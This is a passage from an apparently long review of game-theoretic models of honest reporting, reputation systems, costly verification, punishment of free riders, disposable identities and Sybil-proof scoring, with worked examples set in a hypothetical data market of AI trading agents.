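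Cooperation fails when too many reputations are wrong. It requires 1 − 2*m* to exceed *c*/*b*, where *m* is the chance that a reputation is wrong. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, *m* must be below one third. Above that, an agent that helps gets too little extra help in return to cover its cost, and agents that never help take over. The lies therefore undermine cooperation indirectly, by making agents disagree about who is good.

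Számadó and colleagues conclude that something outside the usual model must support honest reporting. The standard assumptions rule out shared interests, penalties for lying and checks by listeners, because agents meet at most once in a very large population and sending a report doesn't lower the sender's payoff. Checking also raises a problem of "second-order honesty", since other agents have to believe whoever did the checking.

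The result changes when these severe assumptions are relaxed. Nakamaru and Kawata (2004), in *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors*, had earlier modelled defectors that spread good rumours about themselves. According to Számadó and colleagues' summary, cooperators could resist these liars if agents met often enough to compare rumours with their own experience, but liars increased when agents met rarely. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, describe two studies in which players could fake their own reputation or misrepresent someone else's, and players tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable. Ignoring it protects players from lies but leaves them with no information about strangers.

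### Giving reporters a reputation for their reports

Odouard and Price asked whether a reputation system could keep the reports it relies on honest. In their first, simple model, agents pair up at random each round and decide whether to help each other. Each agent then replaces its partner's tag with a 1 for good or a 0 for bad, which the partner's next partner will see. Odouard and Price tested a population of "stern discriminators", which help agents tagged 1, refuse agents tagged 0, and assign tags by stern judging. Whatever the initial tags, everyone follows the rule in the first round and so gets a 1, and from then on everyone helps.

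This population can fend off agents that refuse to help, but it is open to other strategies for two reasons. First, a false report does not reduce the reporter's income, which depends on its own acts and how others treat it, and the tags it gives affect neither. An agent that tags everyone 1 therefore does exactly as well as an honest reporter. Second, since everyone helps, nobody has a 0, so discriminators act the same as agents that help everybody. Agents that help everybody and agents that tag everyone 1 can therefore become common by chance, and agents that never help can then exploit them.

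The second model adds observers and occasional errors. In each round, an agent is an observer with probability *p* and otherwise plays the game. Each observer watches one other agent, so every agent also has probability *p* of being watched. The observer sees what happened and what the watched agent reported, and replaces that agent's tag with a 1 if it agrees with the report or a 0 if it disagrees. Saying nothing when the observer would have reported counts as disagreement, so an agent can't avoid a 0 by withholding bad news.

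The model deals with second-order honesty by letting observers have observers too. It has no final, trusted inspector, but an observer's false judgement carries the same expected penalty as anyone else's false report. With *p* = 0.2, chains of observers are short, averaging only a quarter of an observer per agent, but their length matters less than the fact that a reporter never knows whether anyone is watching.

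Errors reveal traits that would otherwise never show. Agents act against their strategy with a small probability, and assign tags against it with another small probability, so some agents always have bad tags. An agent that would help or praise everybody therefore regularly breaks the rule and can lose its own good tag.

### What a false report costs

The penalty for a false report is the help the reporter later loses because of a bad tag. Normally the next partner refuses to help an agent with a bad tag, so the agent loses help worth *b*. The outcome reverses if exactly one of the tagger and that partner errs. This happens with probability *e* = *ε* + *δ* − 2*εδ*, where *ε* is the chance that an act goes wrong and *δ* is the chance that a tag does. An agent that breaks the rule can expect to lose (1 − 2*e*)*b* in its next game if the tag is still there.

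The agent plays in the next round with probability 1 − *p*. With probability *p* it is an observer instead, and then its tag lasts another round only if nobody is watching it, which has probability 1 − *p*. Each round of waiting also reduces the loss by the factor *w*. If *L* is the expected loss from a tag for breaking the rule, then

*L* = *w*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*e*)*b* + *wp*(1 − *p*)*L*,

and solving for *L* gives

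*L* = *w*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*e*)*b* / (1 − *wp*(1 − *p*)).

Observers judge an agent's report with probability *p*, so an agent that reports falsely loses *pL* on average. With probability 1 − *p*, the agent keeps the tag its partner gave it for its act. An agent that wrongly refuses to help therefore loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average but saves *c*, for a net loss of (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*.

In the file-checking example, *b* is $3 and *c* is $1. If *p* is 0.2, *w* is 0.95 and both error rates are 0.02, then *e* is 0.0392 and *L* is about $2.48. A false report costs about $0.50, and a wrongful refusal costs about $0.98 after subtracting the dollar saved. Both costs are positive, so a rare agent that lies or wrongly refuses does worse than the rest. With the other numbers unchanged, the population remains stable as long as *w* is above about 0.52.

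With more observers, an agent loses more by lying but less by refusing, because it has only one tag and the judgement of its report overwrites the judgement of its act.

| Chance of being watched (*p*) | Expected cost of a false report | Net cost of a wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $0.13 | $1.48 |
| 0.2 | $0.50 | $0.98 |
| 0.4 | $0.82 | $0.22 |

If *p* rises above about 0.46, wrongful refusals become profitable and cooperation is no longer stable. A market could avoid this trade-off by keeping separate scores for an agent's trades and its reports.

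Odouard and Price argue that agents in their model gain nothing by falsely smearing or praising others, because only an agent's own reputation affects its income. Any positive penalty, including 50 cents, is therefore enough to make honesty the better choice. But data sellers compete for customers, so a seller may profit when a rival's reputation suffers. The mechanism could deter only false reports worth up to 50 cents to the seller, so one that brings in 60 cents would be worth making.

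This limit is low enough to make bribery profitable. An agent that wrongly refuses help saves $1 and can expect to lose about $1.98 through its partner's bad tag. But it could offer the partner 60 cents for a good tag instead. The partner has already missed out on the help, and if it accepts, it gains 60 cents and faces an expected penalty of 50 cents. The refuser ends up 40 cents better off than if it had helped.

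Honest mistakes carry the same penalty as lies. An honest reporter that gives the wrong tag one time in fifty loses about a cent per report on average, which should not discourage it much. A more serious limitation is that observers can see the whole chain of events that led to a report, and that each agent has a single tag that everyone accepts. The population also uses stern judging, one of the two rules most prone to error when Hilbe and colleagues gave agents private opinions. The proof therefore applies best to a market with a common record of who did what, such as signed logs, and provides little evidence about agents that rely on scattered observations. The proof also starts from a population that already follows the rule. A population with the tags reversed, where 0 means good, would be equally stable. Observing is free in the model, so who would pay for it in practice remains open.

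### When a reporter gains from lying

Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, dropped the assumption that reporters have nothing to gain. In their model, a reporter knows whether a target is a cooperator or a defector and gives a true or false report to a receiver, who then deals with the target. The reporter's payoff is *r* times what the receiver gets plus *t* times what the target gets, where *r* is its stake in the receiver and *t* its stake in the target. Stakes can be negative, as they are between rivals. The reporter tells the truth if that gives it a higher payoff than lying.

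In the original data sale, a clean file leaves the buyer $300 better off and a dirty one leaves it $500 worse off, while the seller receives $500 either way. Suppose a reviewing agent tells the buyer whether the file is clean, and the buyer believes it. If the file is clean, an honest review leads to a sale and gives the reviewer 300*r* + 500*t*, while calling it dirty gives nothing, so the reviewer is honest if *t* is greater than −0.6*r*. If the file is dirty, calling it clean gives the reviewer 500*t* − 500*r*, so the reviewer is honest if *t* is less than *r*.

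A reviewer with a 10 per cent stake in the buyer's result is therefore honest about both kinds of file only if its stake in the seller is between −6 and 10 per cent. If the seller pays it a 20 per cent commission, it will call dirty files clean. If it works for a rival and gains $50 whenever this seller loses a $500 sale, its stake in the seller is −10 per cent and it will call clean files dirty. It will also call dirty files dirty, so a record of accurate accusations doesn't show that its next accusation is true. A reviewer with no stake in either party is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and in Számadó and colleagues' simulations honesty drifted under that condition.

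Wu and colleagues draw a rule from four such games. A reporter should be honest if the truth helps those in whom it has a positive stake and harms those in whom it has a negative one, and should lie if the truth harms the first group and helps the second. When one stake favors honesty and the other favors lying, as with the commission, the right choice depends on the sizes of the stakes and payoffs. Reporters that estimate these payoffs with some error still choose correctly except in close cases.

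In the helping game, suppose that the receiver helps a target if the report calls it a cooperator, and refuses otherwise. Helping lowers the receiver's payoff by *c* and raises the target's by *b*, whether or not the target is a cooperator. Under Wu and colleagues' conditions, the reporter is honest about a cooperator if *tb* exceeds *rc*, and honest about a defector if *rc* exceeds *tb*. Both conditions cannot hold at once, so, apart from ties, the reporter describes every target the same way and its reports contain no information. A reporter that cares only about the receiver calls everyone a defector, because the receiver then never loses *c* by helping.

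This happens because the game ends after one act and the receiver gains nothing by helping the right agent. In indirect reciprocity, the receiver's own reputation is also at stake, so it matters to the receiver whether the report is true. Wu and colleagues also assume that receivers believe everything they hear. People are more suspicious, and Giardini and colleagues note that they may discount information from someone with an interest in influencing them. A buyer's agent could do the same if it can find out who owns the reviewer.

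Such gains can easily exceed the penalties in Odouard and Price's model. With the numbers above, a reporter loses about a sixth of *b* by making a false report. That would deter the rival that gains $50 from a smear only if the help it could lose were worth about $300 each time.

### Recent models of lying

Some recent models give agents direct reasons to lie, though mostly about themselves. In Hartvigsen (2026), *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model*, 1,600 agents on a grid play against their neighbours. An agent playing tit-for-tat copies the last move its opponent reports making, and that report may be a lie. More successful agents spread, and their tendency to tell the truth can change slightly from one generation to the next.

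Populations that began with an even mix of cooperators and defectors ended in one of two stable states. When agents initially told the truth 75 per cent of the time, truthful cooperators took over and averaged 24 points each per generation. When they initially told it only 65 per cent of the time, lying defectors took over and averaged 20. At the lower rate, defectors that claimed to be cooperators could exploit enough neighbours to spread. When agents ignored such claims, truthfulness drifted at random, much as it did for reporters in Számadó and colleagues' model. Hartvigsen's agents never learn to distrust a liar, which probably makes the dishonest state easier to reach than it would be in a market with records.

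*Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (2026) models more skilful liars. Its agents exchange opinions about how honest other agents are, and each tries to maximise its own reputation for honesty. A liar estimates what the listener already believes and says something only slightly different, so that the lie sounds plausible. *Learned Insignificance of Credibility Signs* uses the same kind of liar, in conversations that can be about any agent's honesty, including the speaker's or the listener's. A buyer that checks only for surprising reports would miss most such lies.

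In *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*, one lie in ten produces a sign, like a blush, that honest statements never produce, so *d* = 0.1 and *f* = 0 in the deterrence condition. If that sign were the only check and listeners excluded a liar permanently, then with *w* = 0.9 and *v* = 1 the threat would deter only lies that gain less than 0.9, slightly less than one round of honest income.

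Agents may also lie to excuse their own conduct. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models excuses that others cannot check, and finds that they let agents misrepresent themselves strategically and make reputations ambiguous. Standing and stern judging both depend on such an excuse, because they do not penalize an agent for refusing to help a bad recipient. An agent that wants to save the $1 for a file check could first post a false accusation against the other seller and then refuse to help it. If the expected penalty for the accusation were 50 cents, the agent would still save money. Odouard and Price's agents cannot do this, because they report on a partner only after dealing with it and then move on to another at random. Image scoring also prevents it, because it treats every refusal as bad, whatever the recipient's reputation.

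## Models of who pays to check, report and punish

In Odouard and Price's model, observers give up nothing to watch other agents. In practice, checking takes computing time and mostly benefits agents that did not do it, so it is what economists call a public good.

Suppose ten buyers' agents use the same data market. Testing a file costs the tester 1 and saves each of the ten agents 0.3, because they all learn whether to avoid the seller. The group saves 3 in total, but the tester ends up 0.7 worse off, so no agent tests, whatever it expects the others to do. If each of the ten tested one file, each would gain 3 and pay 1, for a profit of 2. An agent that then stopped testing would make 2.7, and the other nine would drop to 1.7 each.

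A penalty for not checking solves this free-rider problem if it reduces the idle agent's payoff by at least 0.7 on average. If the others notice only one skipped check in four, the penalty has to be at least 2.8. Suppose that imposing it reduces the enforcer's own payoff by 0.4. The enforcer gains 0.3 from each check that the penalty brings about, so it is worse off unless the penalty brings about at least two checks. Even then, every agent would rather leave the punishing to another. This is second-order free riding, and as Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out in *Why people punish defectors*, second-order free riders get higher payoffs than those who punish.

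Reporting has the same structure, with an added risk. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a simulated market in which a cheated agent can broadcast a warning under its own name. The warning helps everyone else but exposes the sender to retaliation.

If nobody checks or reports, the detection rate *d* falls to zero and the threat of losing future income deters nothing.

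### Checking when nearly everyone is honest

Even a well-paid verifier has little reason to check once the agents it checks have become honest. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves a version of this "Verifier's Dilemma" for blockchains, which are shared ledgers whose users verify each other's entries. It assumes that an honest entry always passes, that the verifier can answer only "success" or "fail", and that checking costs something. Under these assumptions, no system of payments can sustain an equilibrium in which nobody cheats and verifiers always check, because when nobody cheats, a verifier that answers "success" without checking is always right.

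*opML* (2024), which describes a system for verifying machine-learning results on a blockchain, derives an equilibrium in which submitters sometimes cheat and validators sometimes check. The rate of cheating equals the cost of a check divided by the sum of the reward for catching a cheat and the loss from missing one. If a check costs 1, the reward is 15 and the loss is 5, submitters cheat one time in twenty. If they cheated less often, nobody would check. Raising the reward to 95 would reduce cheating to one time in a hundred, but no reward would eliminate it.

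The market's operator can plant errors so that honest checkers have something to find. If it does this to one file in ten and pays 12 for each such file a checker reports, a check earns 1.2 on average and costs 1. Zhao and colleagues accept that this works against lazy verifiers, but a malicious verifier can still file false reports, and testing those reports may be costly too. Their scheme therefore also pays each verifier according to how its report compares with the others', so nobody needs to know the true answer. If the other verifiers are honest, an honest verifier covers its costs and one that guesses cannot expect a profit.

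### Punishing those who do not punish

The most direct answer to second-order free riding is to punish it as well. In the checking example, an agent that failed to fine an idle one would have to pay a fine itself. But somebody has to impose that fine, and Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, point out that the regress has no end. They add that experiments have also found individual punishment poorly suited to this task.

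It is also hard to tell who deserves the second fine. If everyone checks, nobody has to fine anyone, so agents that would never fine look just like the rest. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) explains that such agents can then become common by chance, after which free riders can invade. In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) say that accidental lapses make this worse, because punishers bear a loss each time they punish a lapse, while non-punishers avoid that loss and so spread.

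In the model of *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026), a lasting minority of free riders reveals who is willing to punish, which helps keep second-order free riders (those who cooperate but don't punish) from spreading. A data market that relied on this would have to tolerate some dirty files.

### Withholding help

Panchanathan and Boyd proposed a punishment that benefits the punisher, who refuses to give help and so keeps what helping would have used up. In their model, each agent first decides whether to contribute to a group project at a net loss of *C* to itself. The group then plays rounds of mutual aid. In each round one agent needs help, and each of the others can lose *c* to give it *b*. "Shunners" contribute to the project, help agents in good standing and refuse everyone else. An agent that did not contribute is in bad standing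 for life, and refusing to help it doesn't harm the refuser's standing.

With *n* agents in the group, a chance *e* that intended help fails and a chance *w* of another round, a population of shunners can resist agents that neither contribute nor help if

((*n* − 1)/*n*) · ((1 − *e*)/(1 − *w*)) · (*b* − *c*) · (1 − *we*) > *C*.

In the checking example, *n* is 10 and *C* is 0.7. If *b* = 2, *c* = 1, *w* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.05, the left side is about 8.2, so the threat of losing help could make each agent carry out up to eleven checks. Shunners also do better than agents that help everybody, because they save *c* whenever they refuse someone in bad standing. Accidental lapses, which harm ordinary punishers, benefit shunners.

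One weakness of Panchanathan and Boyd's model is that it assumes everyone in a group knows everyone else's history. They did not analyse what happens when agents disagree about it. Shunners also cannot spread when they are rare in a population that already practises mutual aid but ignores contributions, because they refuse to help the majority for not contributing and the majority then refuses to help them. Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out agents that accept aid in the second stage without giving any, and argued that cooperation breaks down once they appear. In the original model, an agent loses its good standing when it refuses to help someone who deserves it, so whether cooperation survives these agents depends largely on whether the group tracks aid as closely as contributions.

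The condition does not include the project's benefit to the group. Shunning can therefore enforce any rule, including a harmful one, if members lose less by following it than by going without the aid. Sellers' agents could use shunning to enforce a rule against posting bad ratings.

Refusing to deal with an offender can also hurt the group, for instance when a dishonest seller has data that nobody else offers. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) finds that a threat to expel members can still be believable, and sustain cooperation, when the group would rather not shrink.

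### A fund that everyone pays into

Agents can also pay for punishment in advance. Sigmund and colleagues compared individuals who fine free riders at their own expense with individuals who pay into a punishment fund before the joint project starts. The fund has the advantage of exposing second-order free riders even when nobody has offended, because they have not paid into it.

Agents in the model can stay out of the project for a modest fixed income. They imitate whoever earns more and occasionally try another strategy. The table gives the long-run results for a population of 100 when agents always copy better earners and rarely try other strategies.

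| Punishment available | Does it also cover those who do not pay or punish? | Long-run share of punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Fund only | no | 14% pay into the fund |
| Fund only | yes | nearly all pay into the fund |
| Individual fines only | either | 94% fine free riders |
| Both | no | 95% fine free riders themselves |
| Both | yes | nearly all pay into the fund |

These results depend on agents being free not to take part. If everyone has to take part, free riders take over no matter which kind of punishment is available. When agents can opt out, they leave projects that free riders have ruined, which gives cooperation repeated chances to start again.

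The fund costs money even when there is nobody to punish. If each of the ten agents in the checking example pays a fee of 0.5, each agent's profit falls from 2 to 1.5. If an agent could earn 1 elsewhere, the fee must stay below 1. The fund also needs many contributors to pose a threat. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) finds that the fund can run out of money unless it punishes non-payers hard enough to stop them from prevailing.

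According to *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (2015), punishment funds rarely emerge in very large populations unless something else starts them, such as a matching fund that rewards cooperation and later disappears. These models end the regress by assuming a central authority that controls the penalties. Sigmund and colleagues say they leave out how a fund is set up and "who guards the guardians".

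*Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) applies the same idea to the cost of keeping reputations. In its basic model, some agents pay *k* per round to maintain a shared list of good and bad agents, and others use the list without paying. Those who don't pay always earn more, so the payers disappear, along with the list and the cooperation that relied on it. The remedy is to collect the fee first and mark anyone who does not pay as "nasty". Agents then help only those who are good and have paid.

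With *b* = 1.5, *c* = 1 and help failing 1 per cent of the time, a population of payers is stable if *k* is below about 0.49. With a fee of 0.3, about 61 per cent of possible starting mixtures end with payers taking over. Sasaki and colleagues did not fully analyse agents that pay the fee but still help non-payers. Such agents can spread by chance, which is a milder form of second-order free riding.

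### A good name for punishers

A punisher might recover its losses through a better reputation. In *Coevolution of Third-Party Punishment and Punishment Reputation Dependency*, Ozaki and Ihara (2025) let an agent with a bad reputation regain a good one by punishing an agent that refused to help a recipient with a good reputation. In one of their examples, helping lowers the helper's payoff by 10 and raises the recipient's by 15, while punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 10 and the offender's by 20. By their formulas, agents that help good recipients but never punish do better than agents that never help only if they make up more than about 89 per cent of the population. If they also punish, the threshold falls to about 48 per cent.

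Ozaki and Ihara then simulated 100 agents whose respect for punishers could itself evolve. Punishment helped cooperation start but did not help it last, and it seemed to speed up the collapse by penalising accidental failures. Agents benefit from respecting punishers while cooperation is forming, because agents then differ widely in how willing they are to help, and those that punish tend to be more helpful. Later, agents differ less, so punishment reveals less about how helpful they are. Ozaki and Ihara also note that everyone in the model knows everyone's reputation, and that experiments have not clearly shown that people reward punishers.

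Such a reward could also encourage false accusations. The first model rules these out because an agent gains a good reputation only if the donor really did refuse a good recipient. This requires the record to already contain the facts that would be in dispute.

### Why a victim may keep quiet

All these schemes depend on someone revealing the offence. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that a victim may prefer to say nothing and cheat someone else, even though it saw what happened and has a grievance.

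Their example has three traders, Ann, Bob and Carol, who meet in pairs at random times. At each meeting, both traders choose an effort *a*, which lowers their own payoff by *a*² and raises their partner's by *a* + *a*². If both work equally hard, each gains *a*. A trader who shirks while the other works gains *a* + *a*². Suppose all future meetings with one partner are together worth twice as much as a meeting today.

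If only Bob punishes Ann for cheating him, shirking at effort level *a* gains her *a*² and loses her future trade worth 2*a*, so the two can sustain an effort of at most 2. If Carol automatically heard about the cheating and also stopped working with Ann, Ann would lose 4*a*, and the limit would rise to 4. If Carol can hear about it only from Bob, Ann may reach Carol before he does and cheat her as well. The limit then falls to about 2.57, which is still higher than when Bob punishes alone.

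But suppose Ann has cheated Bob, and he meets Carol, who doesn't know. If he tells her, they both shun Ann for good. Bob and Carol then have only each other's trade to lose, so they can sustain an effort of only 2, which is worth 2 to Bob today and 4 later. If he keeps quiet, Carol puts in an effort of 2.57, and Bob can shirk and make about 9.2 at once. He loses Carol's trade afterwards, but 9.2 is more than the total of 6 he would get by telling her. Bob will report Ann truthfully only if the usual effort is 2 or less, which the traders could have managed without any reports.

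Ali and Miller prove that this holds generally. If communities ban offenders permanently, no trader can expect to gain more than it would if each pair relied only on its own threats. The traders in the model can conceal past dealings but cannot invent or alter them, so the result does not depend on false accusations. Bob does not fear revenge either, and he is willing to punish Ann. He stays quiet because the ban on Ann gives him one less reason to behave, and Carol does not know that yet.

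Readmission gives Bob that reason back. If Ann will eventually return to the market, Bob can expect to trade with her again. But if he cheats Carol in the meantime, he becomes an offender himself and may still be excluded when Ann returns. Ali and Miller prove that temporary bans can work better than permanent ones if traders are patient enough or numerous enough. With the patience assumed above, four traders suffice. Each offender's ban has to end at its own random time, because the scheme brings no improvement when everyone is forgiven at once. A platform that wiped all records every January would therefore probably lose the benefit.

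This changes the comparison between long and short bans. In the earlier example, a permanent ban deterred lies worth up to 1.8 and a five-round ban only 0.74, but both figures were calculated with the same *d* of 0.2. If shorter bans made victims willing to report and raised *d* to 0.5, the five-round ban would deter lies worth up to about 1.85. Quick readmission may also limit retaliation, as *Exclusion and Reintegration* (Solda, 2018) found in an experiment with people.

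Rewarding the victim for reporting helps less than one might expect. In Ali and Miller's model, Carol can reward Bob for the news, but in the symmetric case he still cannot earn more from trading with her than the most he could get from any arrangement between just the two of them. Public records of meetings work much better. If everyone knows that Ann and Bob met, and each can prove what happened, others can tell from Bob's silence that he is hiding something, and permanent bans become effective. Traders could arrange this by signing and time-stamping a notice before each deal and sending it to a public repository. If they can prove only that they met, however, both will falsely claim that they worked.

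### What changes with software agents

A trading platform for AI agents could easily keep such a repository, since it already handles the orders. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that signatures and tamper-evident logs also make it easier to verify how a result was produced, including the model, tools and data sources. A buyer's agent would then find it hard to hide that it bought a file. Proving whether the file was clean would be harder, and in that respect the market may be closer to the case where traders can prove only that they met.

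Some checks cost so little that they remove the public-good problem. An agent will test a claim for its own benefit if the test costs 0.2 and saves it 0.3. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard format for claims that programs can verify. A program can check a measurement or a citation by fetching the recorded source and comparing it with the claim. Inferences and analogies are harder to check, and if a language model judges them, a second run may give a different answer. The format also does not stop a seller from inventing a source on a server it controls. In the data sale, counting records and finding exact duplicates is easy, but deciding whether a sarcastic message has the right label requires judgement.

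*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends delegating a task only if the result can be verified precisely. It recommends splitting tasks that are too subjective, costly or complex to verify until tests or proofs can check each part. Splitting suits programming better than labelling, because smaller batches of labels still need the same judgement.

A platform can fund more expensive checks by charging every agent, which ten separate agents cannot do on their own. If it collects 0.1 from each agent and pays one of them 1 to test a file, every agent comes out 0.2 ahead. An agent that refuses to pay loses access, so nobody has to volunteer to punish it. Relying on volunteers may be especially unwise with current language models. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), giving agents the option to punish each other did not increase cooperation at any model size.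 In *Internal vs. External* (2026), language model agents deliberated about rules for their group. In 30 runs, they never proposed that agents pay to punish each other, and the only penalties they proposed were ones an administrator would carry out.

The platform still has to make sure its paid checkers do the work, which is the Verifier's Dilemma again. It may also enforce its rules poorly, because if it earns a commission on every sale, it loses income whenever it removes a busy seller.

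Charging everyone does not make an expensive check worthwhile either. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) observes that agents make it cheaper to find and combine services, but do not make it equally cheaper to confirm that the results are good enough to use. Checking remains difficult where it takes expertise, context or professional judgement, although better evaluation tools may help. If a specialist charges 50 to review a file's labels and each agent saves 0.3, the review is worth its price only in a market with at least 167 agents. In a smaller market, the group loses less by leaving the labels unchecked, so a seller can lie about them with little risk.

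## Theory of disposable identities and colluding raters

The models so far assume that a banned seller stays banned. In many online markets it can simply open a new account, which Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) call whitewashing. Suppose a new identity costs *m*, measured in rounds of honest income, and buyers trust a new seller as much as an old one. A seller caught lying then pays *m* in the next round and carries on as before, so honesty pays only as long as

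*g* ≤ *w* · *d* · *m*.

With *w* = 0.9, *d* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.5, the limit is 0.09, whereas a permanent ban deterred lies worth up to 1.8. A seller that earns $100 a week will now lie to save $10.

To bring the limit back to 1.8, a new identity would have to cost 10, which is everything an honest seller can expect to earn. To deter a lie that saves 1, the cost *m* has to be about 5.6. Honest newcomers have to pay it too. An agent whose project has an even chance of ending each week can expect to earn only 2 in total, so it would never join.

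### Why newcomers pay

A market can also discourage participants from taking new identities by treating newcomers badly. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population whose members meet in random pairs. Each member of a pair gains 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gains 2 and the other loses 1. Newcomers replace a fraction α of the players each round. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can change names for free, and nobody can tell a renamed player from a real newcomer.

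If names were permanent, players could sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a cheater can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could instead agree that everyone will cheat forever after a single offence. Nobody would then want to offend first, but one accident or one malicious player would end all cooperation.

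A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers cooperate anyway because that is how they become veterans. If a tenth of the players leave each round, veterans have to cheat newcomers about 58 per cent of the time to deter cheating among themselves. At that rate, a veteran that cheats another veteran gains 1 immediately but loses 1 on average by returning as a newcomer. The average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. Here that is about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

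Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players can change names freely and occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than one in which players distrust newcomers. Others can't tell a cheat that has changed its name from a real newcomer, so all newcomers, including honest ones, must be worse off than veterans by enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

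Dues take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and card traders who expect the newcomer to send a card first. In the data market, new sellers might have to give their files away for a while. Doing so for eight weeks would cost a seller about 5.7, enough to stop an established seller from lying to save 1.

An explicit entry fee serves the same purpose, but a fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating can keep poor ones out. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a tenth of the players leave each round and money matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to rich ones. The fee would have to be about 111 to stop rich players from cheating and then paying again to re-enter. A poor player gains at most 10 over its whole stay, so it would not join.

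Their preferred remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who each person is and certifies one pseudonym per person for each market. Cryptography lets the intermediary sign the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Players can then refuse to trust anyone without a certificate, which makes full cooperation possible again without revealing real names. Because the scheme depends on limiting each participant to one identifier, and agents can be copied easily, a market for AI agents would have to issue the identifiers to their owners.

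### Fake accounts that praise their owner

A party with many identities can use them all at once. Suppose a buyer's agent has bought three good files from seller X and two from seller S, and rates them 3 and 2. S then registers three fake accounts, each of which gives S a rating of 2:

```
buyer --3--> X

buyer --2--> S <--2-- fake 1
             S <--2-- fake 2
             S <--2-- fake 3
```

If the market adds up the ratings each seller receives, S goes from 2 to 8 and overtakes X, which still has 3. Averaging the ratings would not help, because the fakes could give S any rating.

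Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that every symmetric score has this weakness. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on which account belongs to whom. S can register a fake twin of every other account and copy all the ratings between them. X's twin then has the same pattern of ratings as X, so a symmetric score must give S's fake account the same reputation as X, however good that is. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, adds that no symmetric score can fully protect its rankings even if each attacker may create only one extra account.

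A score can resist such attacks if it starts from an account the observer already trusts, such as the observer's own. The max-flow score treats ratings as pipes and measures how much trust could flow from the buyer to each seller. S still scores 2, because the only pipe from the buyer to S or its fakes has a capacity of 2. Ratings from the fakes don't raise S's score, because trust from the buyer can reach the fakes only through S.

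S can still damage a rival that depends on its recommendation. Suppose the buyer rates seller Y at 1 and S rates Y at 2. Y then has a max-flow score of 3, ahead of S. If S withdraws its rating, Y falls to 1 and S overtakes it. Loiseau therefore classes max-flow as protecting scores but not rankings. PathRank instead ranks accounts by the shortest chain of trust from the buyer to each one. S can be a link only in the shortest chains to accounts farther from the buyer than itself, so it can harm only accounts it already outranks.

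In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out another weakness of max-flow. No fake can score higher than its owner, but S can praise its fakes until each of them also scores 2. If the buyer gives every account credit equal to its score, S and three fakes together get 8, and S and a hundred fakes get 202, even though S has delivered only two good files. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) accept that fake accounts will benefit their owner and try to limit how much by combining personalised scores with decay.

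These scores also make it harder for new sellers to start trading. A seller that nobody has rated has no chain of trust to the buyer and scores zero, which is another way of imposing dues on newcomers. Because each buyer has its own starting point, the market cannot publish a single score that suits everyone. Its operator could choose some trusted accounts as a common starting point, but buyers would then have to trust the operator's choice.

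### Paying raters to predict each other

Even raters who are separate parties may lie, or not bother to test what they rate. If the truth comes out later, the market can pay them for accuracy. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes a payment method, called peer prediction, for cases where the truth never comes out. It uses each rater's report to forecast what another rater will say, and pays the first rater according to how accurate the forecast is.

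Suppose half of all files are good and half are bad. A reviewer's test passes 85 per cent of good files and 45 per cent of bad ones. Two reviewers test the same file separately, and each reports "good" or "bad" without seeing the other's report. If the file fails the first reviewer's test, there is a 54 per cent chance that it passed the second's. Paying the reviewers only for agreeing would therefore encourage the first to report "good" despite the failed test.

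Peer prediction corrects for this. If the first reviewer says "good", the operator's forecast gives a 71 per cent chance that the second will say "good" too. If the first says "bad", the forecast is 54 per cent. The operator then pays the first reviewer $1.25 plus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the second reviewer's actual report. (The logarithm is negative, and the $1.25 keeps the payment above zero.)

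| First reviewer's report | Payment if the second says "good" | Payment if the second says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | $0.91 | $0.01 |
| "bad" | $0.63 | $0.48 |

If the second reviewer is honest, a first reviewer with a bad test result earns 56 cents on average by reporting it and just under 50 cents by saying "good". With a good test result, it earns 65 cents by reporting it and about 58 cents by saying "bad". The first reviewer is therefore better off telling the truth in both cases, even when it expects the second to disagree. It does not need to calculate anything if it trusts the operator's forecasts.

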